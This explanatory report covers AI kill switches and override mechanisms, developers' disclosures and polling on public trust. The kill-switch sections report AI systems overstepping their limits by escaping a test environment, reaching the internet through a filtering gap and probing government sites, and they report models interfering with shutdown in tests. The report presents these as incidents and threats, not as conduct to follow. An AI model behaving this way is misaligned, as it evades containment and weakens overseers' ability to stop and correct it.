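# How publicizing shutdown and override mechanisms shapes trust in AI developers

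## What are AI shutdown and override mechanisms, and what do developers say about theirs?

An AI shutdown mechanism, popularly called a "kill switch", is any technical means of rapidly stopping an AI system or cutting off what it needs to run. The idea comes from heavy industry, where refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Shutdown mechanisms became prominent in public debate about AI during 2026. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, published accounts of how they stop their own systems, and politicians in California and the US Congress proposed making such mechanisms mandatory. Such news can reassure people that someone is in control, but it can also suggest that the technology is dangerous enough to need an emergency stop.

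The simplest way for a company to shut down a model that runs on its own servers is to cut their power or network connection. An override is a person's ability to halt, reverse or replace a particular action or decision of an AI system while the system keeps running. For example, a loan officer might approve an application that the software rejected. An emergency plan is a written procedure that says who does what, and how fast, when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. A hospital's plan might name the engineer who takes a faulty diagnostic model offline and the doctors who read the scans in the meantime, and state how many minutes each of them has to act.

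A kill switch is a whole set of actions that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, according to Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. He says companies that have not decided in advance how to respond "have no prayer" of making it work.

### The levels at which someone can stop a system

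Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji published *AI Kill Switches* in November 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. The paper sorts possible interventions by level, from physical hardware up to the software through which a model acts. At the hardware level, someone can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center. At the network level, someone can block one internet address or sever the connections among many. Further up, someone can restrict access to the model's API, the interface through which outside programs send it requests, or block its harness, the software around the model that turns its output into actions such as running code or opening web pages. Without its harness, a model can still produce text but can't do much with it.

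Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner," and point out that this may not be the developer. In the usual commercial arrangement, either the developer or a cloud company that rents them out owns the chips and the building. Data-center operators and internet providers share control of the network. The developer decides who may use a model it serves from its own systems, but loses most of that power once it releases a model for download. Whoever deployed an agent, meaning an AI program that carries out tasks with some independence, can stop it by denying it computing power, as the computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot explained in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026).

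This division of control is a large part of why there is no single red button. A factory can have one switch that turns off every machine because one firm owns all the machines and keeps them in one place. No one person controls AI as a whole, as Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research told RTL Today. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) notes that even a single large model may run in data centers around the world, built to keep working when one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of them. Papernot gives the hard case of an AI system that spreads a computer worm. Stopping the original program would achieve little, since someone would have to stop the worm on every infected device.

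Shutting down an AI system can also cause damage. Cutting power to one chip inconveniences almost nobody, but cutting power to a data center takes down every other service that runs there, possibly including a hospital's. Whoever orders a shutdown therefore has to work out where the incident is coming from, what action would end it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that action, how to reach them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer, whom a developer can cut off, with an agent that has escaped its confinement without the deployer's knowledge, which may require several broader interventions at once. In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

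Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", that a global one is close to impossible, and that local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. The term "kill switch" covers both, though nobody knows how to build the global kind. A developer that announces a kill switch almost certainly means a way to stop its own model on machines it controls, but members of the public may well picture a global one.

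### Four kinds of disclosure

A developer can tell the public that a mechanism exists, explain how it works, report how it performed in a test, or report that staff have used it. Saying only that a mechanism exists reveals little, because any company that controls its system's power supply can truthfully say it can shut the system down. An explanation of how the mechanism works lets outside engineers criticize the design, but not check how it performs in practice. A test result is direct evidence of whether the system stops when told to, provided that readers also learn who ran the test, under what conditions, and how often the mechanism failed. Reports of actual use reveal the most, but they are awkward to publish because they normally include an account of what went wrong.

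Claims about shutdown mechanisms are harder to check than to publish. If a company shuts down a public chatbot, millions of customers notice. If it halts a training run inside its own research cluster, outsiders may see no sign of it, and the public has only the company's word that the halt happened, when and why. A promise to stop under certain conditions reveals less than any of the four kinds of disclosure, because it tells the public what the company intends to do but not whether it has the means to do it.

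### What developers have said

The best-known early statement came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The agreement covered a business decision and did not specify any device for stopping a system that was already running, although some news reports called it a kill switch. The signatories also agreed to publish their safety frameworks, and anyone could check whether they had. The promise to stop, however, would be tested only when a company found that one of its own models had crossed a threshold the company had set.

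OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since published far more specific material, most of it after July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says that when the company's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so they do not have to prove that something is wrong before stopping a run. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases, but that people run the process for now.

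An incident soon showed how the arrangements worked in practice. On 20 September, an agent in a training run used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan, whose account draws on OpenAI's own incident report, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The 30-minute rule seems meant for cases like this, in which a supposedly offline training run reaches the internet. If it applied, responders overshot it by about two hours. Outsiders can make that comparison only because OpenAI published both the rule and the timings, though they cannot check the timings.

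OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In a statement quoted in Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. In August it had already disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another case, in which staff withdrew access to an internal model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and later restored limited access.

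Managers decide on a pause of this sort and it lasts for days or weeks, whereas a shutdown mechanism has to act in seconds or minutes. A pause is also so hard to observe from outside that published accounts of the autumn one differ on when it began. Condon, writing for the Associated Press, placed the decision hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gave the dates as 20 September to 1 October, citing the company's later account. Both may be right if the company first stopped work and only afterwards announced a general halt, but an outsider can't settle this.

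OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings together the company's safeguards. The most widely repeated detail was that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, and 日本時事新聞 explained the delay. Before a model produces output, the computing infrastructure checks that the job has permission to run. It stores the answer for a short while instead of checking every time, so a job can continue briefly after staff withdraw its permission. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Because the stop acts on the infrastructure, it works even if a researcher did not include an off switch in their program. If Control Room itself breaks down, model output also stops. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, had suggested to Hall a similar safeguard for every data-center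 chip, which would operate only if it received a "keep-alive" message each minute.

The 35 seconds and September's two and a half hours measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI became some 250 times faster. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, while the two and a half hours started at the alert and included all the time before anyone successfully intervened. Control Room shortens only the last step, after the decision to intervene. OpenAI also gives the 35-second figure for research workloads, not for the products its customers use.

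The published design is detailed enough for an engineer to judge whether it makes sense, but confirming the 35-second figure would take an observer inside the company with permission to halt a job and time it. The oversight that 日本時事新聞 described for these safeguards is largely internal, consisting of a safety advisory group of staff and a safety and security committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Third parties test the most capable models before release, but this is not the same as testing the shutdown mechanism. Outside access is possible when a company wants it. After the July breach, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research produced their own investigation reports. However, The Next Web reported that OpenAI did not give its incident logs to Representative Greg Casar, who called the refusal deeply concerning.

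OpenAI publishes information about incidents voluntarily. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, said in Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. The company has set its own deadlines: six business days for a case that is ready for disclosure, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving third parties. It published the report on the September escape five days after the event. Whether the company meets its deadlines is one of the few things outsiders can verify about this process, provided it gives the true date of the incident.

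In mid-September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested to the BBC that kill switches may need to be mandatory. Both Hall and RTL Today picked up the comment. Clark was suggesting a safeguard mandate, a legal duty to have a safeguard whether or not its details are public. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would create one. A disclosure mandate, by contrast, is a legal duty to publish or report what safeguards exist. Clark's remark is a policy opinion and gives outsiders nothing to check about Anthropic's own ability to stop Claude.

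Other developers have made conditional statements in their safety frameworks. Meta's February 2025 framework provided for halting development of a model that reached its "critical" level of risk. In its August 2025 framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would temporarily shut a system down completely if letting it run would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. This revision describes a threat to shutdown mechanisms more than the mechanisms themselves. Readers can hold the companies to the wording of these documents, but cannot tell from them whether the companies could carry out a shutdown quickly. The companies' leaders also disagree about the pace of AI development. Musk backed Anthropic's September call to slow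 AI progress, according to Hall, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, according to RTL Today.

### Trust, perceived risk and political support

These statements can affect at least three separate attitudes in their audience. Trust in the developer is a willingness to rely on a company because one believes it is competent, honest and well-intentioned. Perceived risk is how likely and how severe people think a technology's harms are. Political support is approval of a law, a project or the continued development of a technology. People mix these together in everyday talk about whether the public "trusts AI", and it is easy to report a change in one as a change in another.

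OpenAI's disclosure of the September escape shows how trust in a developer, perceived risk, and support for regulation and further development can move in different directions. Someone who reads that an agent got online, that the automatic stop failed, and that OpenAI published all this within the week might think better of the company's honesty and worse of its competence, so their trust in it could rise or fall. Their perception of risk would probably rise, since they have learned that an AI system can escape a closed environment. They might also become more supportive of a law requiring kill switches and less supportive of training even more powerful models. A pollster who asked only about trust in the company would miss most of these changes.

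Precautionary information is researchers' term for a message that protective measures have been taken or advised against a possible harm. News that a developer has built a shutdown mechanism is a clear example, and there are two rival predictions about its effect. One is a reassurance effect, in which people see the safeguard as evidence of control, so their perceived risk falls or their trust rises. The other is an alarm effect, in which people see the safeguard as evidence of danger and their perceived risk rises. Press coverage of the September incident shows how readily people can see a shutdown mechanism as evidence of danger when it has failed. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* ended with "and its kill switch failed". Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told RTL Today that talk of kill switches can feed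 the misleading idea that the greatest danger of AI is a machine with a will of its own, when our growing dependence on such systems is the more concrete risk.

The two predictions contradict each other about perceived risk, and an experiment can test them by giving two groups the same description of an AI system and mentioning the kill switch to only one group. They need not conflict about trust, because a person can become more afraid of the technology and also more confident in the company that took precautions against it. The result may also depend on what people believed beforehand. Learning that a kill switch exists may alarm people who had never imagined that an AI system might need stopping, but reassure those who already feared that nobody could stop one.

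## Do people want an off switch, and do they trust the companies that would build it?

Americans overwhelmingly favor an off switch for AI when pollsters propose one, and most have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pollsters have measured these attitudes separately, and someone can want an off switch without thinking better of a company that has one.

### The AI Policy Institute survey

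The most direct evidence that people want an off switch is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that researches and polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Eighty-six percent agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure.

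Agreement varied little by party (88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans) but more by age. Among voters under 35, 74% agreed and 13% disagreed, while among those 65 and over, 94% agreed and 2% disagreed. In the age breakdowns that the AI Policy Institute (2026) published with the report, the oldest voters were also the most worried about AI and the least willing to let companies set their own safety standards.

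| Age | Agree there should be an off switch | Prefer company-led safety standards | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 74% | 35% | 41% |
| 35–49 | 83% | 22% | 50% |
| 50–64 | 87% | 32% | 53% |
| 65 and over | 94% | 15% | 73% |

Each age band contains only about 200 to 300 people, so the rise in support for company-led standards between the second and third rows may be due to chance.

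In its question on standards, the institute told respondents that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies understand the technology best and should lead, while others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Under the company-led option, companies would also have judged whether they were meeting their own standards. Voters preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%, with 14% unsure. Support for the government option was 67% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans.

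The respondents were volunteers from opt-in web panels, not a random sample of voters. A margin of error covers only the chance variation in random sampling, so it can't account for ways in which volunteers differ from other voters. The institute weighted its results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It also points to a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar answers. YouGov relies on volunteers too, so that exercise could not have revealed a bias common to both panels.

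### How much weight the 86% can bear

People answering agree-or-disagree questions tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The institute gave respondents no argument against an off switch, no drawback and no alternative. When it asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, each with an objection or an alternative, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

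The order of the questions may also have helped. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists every question and answer, the off switch comes third in a series of statements about control. The first presents as fact that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and adds that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. The second is that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Voters who had just read both would have found an off switch an obvious remedy.

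Far more people may also agree with a statement than choose a matching policy when they have alternatives. Eighty-two percent agreed with the statement about AI smarter than humans, but when the institute offered the same voters a choice between mandatory guardrails and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose the guardrails and only 21% chose the ban. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the ban would have covered more systems than the statement did. But many people who agreed with the statement evidently preferred a milder way of acting on it.

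A second poll gives a rough idea of how much the wording matters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) put questions in both formats to 1,004 likely voters in February. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In the poll, 69% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms for human operators to "promptly shut them down", while 3% disagreed. The same people also chose between two short arguments. The first, which 77% chose, was for human control and included the words "powerful AI should have a dependable off-switch". The second, which 11% chose, was that hard control rules slow progress and that safety should come from engineering, monitoring and fast fixes.

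Agreement therefore dropped by about six points, and opposition rose from 3% to 11%, once people saw the opposing argument. The comparison is loose, because the winning argument also called for builders to be honest and for people to understand what a system is doing, and someone might have chosen it for either reason. Still, it suggests that people's tendency to agree with survey statements raised the 86% somewhat but doesn't explain most of it. Respondents also didn't agree with everything. Only 69% agreed, strongly or somewhat, with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

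It is harder to tell what people pictured when they agreed. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that its statement "did not specify a mechanism", so respondents may have pictured a local switch or a worldwide one, which nobody knows how to build. The statement also left open who would control the switch and who would check that it worked. Because the statement used the word "guaranteed", most of the 86% may have had in mind something stronger than a developer's own shutdown mechanism.

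Both sponsors have an interest in the result. The release for an earlier poll, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), quotes a statement that voters are deeply concerned about AI's risks and "want lawmakers to act". An organization with that message has a reason to choose questions that produce large majorities. The headline claim that 86% "want" a guaranteed off switch is also a little stronger than the agreement respondents expressed. To its credit, the institute published the full wording and all the breakdowns, which makes these criticisms possible.

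Pollsters without a stake in AI policy have found similarly large majorities on related questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed.

A large majority can hold a view without feeling strongly about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Many people who want an off switch probably don't follow news about who has built one.

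### The data center comparison

The AI Policy Institute survey also includes the closest thing in the polling to a test of whether promised safeguards win people over. The institute described three policies for data centers "in your community":

- a ban on new ones
- permission to build them with no AI-specific regulation
- permission to build them with guardrails on the AI systems they run

It then asked voters to choose between each pair of options. They preferred the ban to data centers with no AI rules by 57% to 21%, but preferred data centers with guardrails to the ban by 47% to 38%. Between the two kinds of data center, 73% chose guardrails and 6% chose no rules.

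The description of the ban was identical both times, so the 19-point fall in its support came from the change in the alternative. Voters could switch their answer without changing their mind about data centers. For example, someone who likes a regulated data center best, a ban second and an unregulated data center least would choose the ban over the unregulated data center, but the regulated data center over the ban. On balance, about a fifth of voters seem to have switched in this way. The drop was similar in both parties, from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans.

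This is evidence about political support, and it is stronger than the 86% because voters had to make a trade-off. It suggests that people will accept a nearby AI facility with safeguards that they would otherwise block. The AI Policy Institute went further in its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), and described "majority support once safety guardrails are attached". But the regulated data center had only 47% against the ban, and reached a majority only when the alternative was a data center with no rules.

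The comparison can't isolate the effect of an off switch, because the guardrails offered did not explicitly include one. The institute said the guardrails could include requirements on safety, security and transparency, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. Any of these might have persuaded people. The help for workers is a strong candidate, because the Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

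The data center without guardrails was also described in unusually unappealing terms. Respondents read that the makers of AI models would face no additional regulation and that users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. A company that has no safeguard usually just doesn't mention the subject. Part of the 19 points may therefore measure how much people dislike an explicit promise of no rules, and a data center described without any reference to rules might have done better than 21%.

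The institute says it used split samples, in which different people see different wordings, for some topics, but all 1,007 respondents answered all three of these questions. If they answered in the published order, they had just chosen guardrails over no rules by 73% to 6% when they were asked to choose between guardrails and the ban, and some may have wanted to be consistent. The guardrails were also legal requirements, so voters were reacting to a mandate rather than to a company's announcement that it had taken precautions. The institute did not ask whether the guardrails made them trust the company or think AI less dangerous.

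### Trust and concern in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Another 21% had "some" trust and 3% had "a lot".

Other polls had similar results. A CNBC and Generation Lab poll asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, and at least 65% distrusted each one, according to TechSpot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, though "businesses" includes banks and shops that use AI. In Britain, three in five people told YouGov they were not fans of the AI giants, according to Hale's October article, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026).

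These questions ask for an overall rating. A typical example, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), asked Americans on 13 November to rate the leaders of major AI companies. Someone who thinks these leaders are brilliant engineers with bad motives would have to give one answer covering both opinions. Knowing which part of trust is missing would be more useful for predicting how people will react to a shutdown mechanism.

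Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac similarly found that 47% wanted US companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

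Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported similar unease in a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which recruits its panel by random selection. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The same poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or over, the reverse of what the AI Policy Institute found. The two polls asked different questions of different populations, but the young people who join opt-in panels may also be unusually relaxed about AI. If so, the age gap on the off switch may be smaller than the table shows.

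AP-NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, and on the 25th OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had got online and that the automatic stop had failed. AP-NORC did not publish separate results for people interviewed before and after the news, so we can't tell from its poll whether the disclosure changed opinion. Longer trends show little change. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, even though the July breakout and OpenAI's August account of its shutdown procedures came in between. Pew found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and again in June 2026, and never less than 50% in between. Over those three years companies signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks. Such announcements may have had no effect, other news may have offset their effect, or most people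 may never have heard of them.

### From wanting a switch to trusting its maker

Most Americans want AI safeguards and also distrust the industry. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 60% must have held both views. People who want an off switch therefore need not trust the company that provides one.

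Distrust may even be the reason people want an off switch. A landlord asks a new tenant for a deposit because he can't be sure the tenant will look after the flat. The deposit makes him more willing to hand over the keys, but he doesn't think the tenant any more honest than before. The data center voters may have reasoned the same way. They became more willing to accept the building if the law bound the AI systems inside it, but we can't tell from this whether they thought better of the owner.

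Some of the polling fits this reading. In the AI Policy Institute survey, the oldest voters were the most supportive of an off switch and the least willing to let companies set the standards, although a pattern across age groups may not hold among individuals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Demand for rules rises with pessimism, but many optimists want more regulation too, so fear can't be the only reason people want it.

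People may instead distrust AI companies partly because they see no safeguards, in which case showing them one would help. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and only 12% thought they were. Some of the 76% might trust a company more if it explained how it stops its models.

The effect of an off switch on trust depends largely on why people distrust these companies. Evidence of a working shutdown mechanism directly addresses doubts about a developer's competence, but it does little to address suspicion of its motives if the company itself controls the switch. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of adults thought AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power. Yet 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so most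 people don't see the industry as simply malicious. The effect also depends on which harm people fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm autonomously. News of an off switch mainly addresses the fear of autonomous agents, although a developer can also use one to cut off a malicious customer.

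In the polls, people prefer safeguards that the company does not control alone.

Voters preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. An outside inspector might therefore build more trust than the switch itself. Giving the government control of the switch would not necessarily win trust, since many people also distrust government. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

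### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether hearing about an off switch changes trust, researchers could give everyone the same short description of a developer and its latest model, then randomly assign each person one of four endings. The first group would read nothing about shutdown. The second would read that the company had built and tested a mechanism to stop the model. The third would read about the same mechanism, but also that the law required it and that an outside inspector had tested it successfully. The fourth would read that the company had no such mechanism.

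The comparison between silence and the company's announcement matters most to a developer, and the data center questions did not include it. Researchers could use the group that reads about the inspector to test whether verification adds anything, although they would need another group to separate the inspector's effect from the law's. They could use the group that reads that there is no mechanism to measure how much of an apparent benefit comes from people's dislike of being told there is none.

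Afterwards, everyone would rate the company's competence, honesty and intentions separately, estimate how likely and how severe harm from the model would be, and say whether they would accept the company's data center nearby. The answers should be points on a scale, such as "very incompetent" to "very competent", because people tend to agree with statements they are given. About a week before the experiment, researchers should also ask people how much they trust AI companies and whether they believe anyone could stop a dangerous system. Asking on the same day might introduce the idea of a runaway AI to the group that is supposed to hear nothing about it.

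Such a study would have to be large. If 24% of the uninformed group trusted the company, researchers would need about 1,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 29%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The four groups would total about 4,800 people, nearly five times the AI Policy Institute's sample. Detecting a rise to 34% would take only about 320 people per group.

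If the company's announcement raised ratings of its competence and honesty, the developer's interpretation of the 86% would be right. If people became more willing to accept the data center but rated the company no higher, the switch would be working like the landlord's deposit. If estimates of harm also rose, the announcement would have alarmed people, regardless of its effect on trust or political support. Researchers should then ask everyone the same questions a month later, because a developer gains little from a rise in trust that fades within days.

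## Does announcing a precaution reassure people or alarm them?

Researchers have run similar experiments on mobile phone radiation since 2003, and on average news of a precaution has made people slightly more worried. Phones and the base stations they connect to emit radiofrequency electromagnetic fields. Most health authorities see no convincing evidence that these fields harm anyone at permitted strengths, but some uncertainty remains, and many authorities recommend precautions such as using a headset. Böhmert's *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (2018) cites a count in which health authorities in 20 of 35 countries gave such advice. Some officials also hoped that precautions would ease public concern.

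In a typical experiment, all participants read the same short text about radiation and exposure limits, and some, chosen at random, also read about a precaution. Everyone then rates how dangerous the radiation seems.

### The Innsbruck experiments

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, reported two experiments with students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. In the first, 246 people read that there was a widespread debate about the risks of "electrosmog" and that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. A control group read nothing about precautions. Each of the other participants read one of three additions:

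- the commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure "as low as possible"
- many local communities demanded that base stations stay away from schools, hospitals and day care facilities
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in areas where people spend long periods

Everyone then answered "how threatened do you feel about electrosmog?" on a scale from 1 to 7. All three precaution groups felt more threatened than the control group. The overall difference was statistically significant (F = 3.95, p = 0.009). The separate differences for the communities' demands and the Swiss limits were also significant, but the difference for the commission's recommendation was not quite significant (p = 0.074). Wiedemann and Schütz gave no standardized effect size, but based on their F value, the precaution texts accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Before the experiment they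 had also asked about six other risks, including nuclear power and crime. The groups did not differ on those, so the precaution groups probably didn't start out with more fearful people.

None of the three additions told participants that their own authorities had protected them, though. An Austrian who reads that Switzerland has made its limits ten times stricter learns that a neighboring country takes the danger seriously, and may also conclude that Austrians lack the same protection. The AI equivalent would be reading that another country requires kill switches, not that the developer of the chatbot on your phone has installed one.

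The second experiment had only 84 participants. The precaution this time was that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where base stations went. People who read this felt a little more threatened on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Larger samples and smaller effects

Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006), in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, surveyed 639 people at two universities in the German- and French-speaking parts of Switzerland. Information about precautions again raised perceived risk. The researchers concluded that risk managers who adopt precautions merely to reassure the public "will probably fail".

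The results were less clear when the research expanded to nine countries. In *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) gave some participants a text with no precaution and others a text with one of several types. They also varied how the message was framed and whether people rated phones or base stations first. One version said that some experts "strongly recommend that young children should not use cell phones at all". The results only partly supported the hypothesis that precautions raise perceived risk, and the effects differed between countries and were weaker than in earlier research. The study found no support for the opposite idea, that precautions calm people.

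Böhmert combined the comparable experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across studies. Precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.27) and of base stations by 0.18 (0.11 to 0.25). The rise of 0.15 for electromagnetic fields in general was not statistically significant. These effects are small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The median person in the precaution group would be more worried about base stations than about 57% of the control group, compared with 50% if the precaution made no difference. The estimates for phones and base stations rest on only three studies, each of which supplied one or more comparisons.

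Most of this research comes from one group of connected researchers. Wiedemann co-wrote the early experiments and examined the dissertation of Böhmert, who co-wrote the later ones and also publishes as Boehmert. This is less worrying because the group has repeatedly published results that did not support its hypothesis.

In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tested 1,717 Australians chosen to resemble the general population. Some read only that there was no established evidence of harm from radiation within the legal limits. Others also read that harm "cannot be completely ruled out" and that the radiation safety agency recommended measures such as headsets and shorter calls. The average danger rating was 4.35 out of 7 with the advice and 4.21 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported that they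 could not replicate the alarm effect, but with about 280 people in each group, they had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.14 in the meta-analysis.

### Does simple advice avoid the problem?

The newest experiment seems to offer communicators a way to avoid alarming people. *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,040 Germans and 1,129 Greeks that covered 5G mobile networks. One group read basic information. Another also read simple advice on reducing exposure from their own phones. A third read the advice plus an explanation of the difference between prevention, which means acting against a proven risk, and precaution, which means acting against an unproven one. The researchers expected the explanation to calm people.

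They measured perceived risk by asking how concerned, worried and afraid people were, how dangerous the fields would be if people took no precautions, and how dangerous they would be if people did. Compared with the basic text, the longer explanation significantly raised worry (by 0.19 standard deviations), but simple advice did not. One could take this to mean that simple advice is harmless and long explanations backfire.

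Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues did not establish that the longer explanation alarmed people more than the simple advice alone, though it clearly failed to calm them. The simple advice itself raised the perceived danger of taking no precautions from 3.90 to 4.26, or 0.27 standard deviations. Average worry was 3.31 after the basic text, 3.44 after the simple advice and 3.61 after the longer explanation. These two increases were similar in size, and neither was statistically significant by itself, but the total increase was. The researchers found no significant difference on any measure when they compared the simple advice directly with the longer explanation.

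A companion study by Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, had similar results. Among 727 Germans, precautionary information raised the perceived danger of taking no precautions from 3.21 to 3.56 but did not significantly raise worry. Among 721 Greeks, it had no significant effect on any measure of risk.

The averages all moved in the same direction, although each result looks like a failure to find an alarm effect. The table compares people who read only basic information with people who also read simple advice. The Australian figures are danger ratings and the others are worry ratings, all on seven-point scales.

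| Study | People compared | Basic text | With advice | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehmert and colleagues, Australia | 560 | 4.21 | 4.35 | 0.10 |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues (2025), Germany | 727 | 2.61 | 2.77 | 0.11 |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues (2025), Greece | 721 | 3.85 | 3.97 | 0.07 |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues (2026), both countries | 1,438 | 3.31 | 3.44 | 0.08 |

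Weighting the four differences by sample size gives an average of about 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. The calculation is rough because the questions were not identical. It suggests that simple advice does alarm people, but too slightly for any one of these studies to detect.

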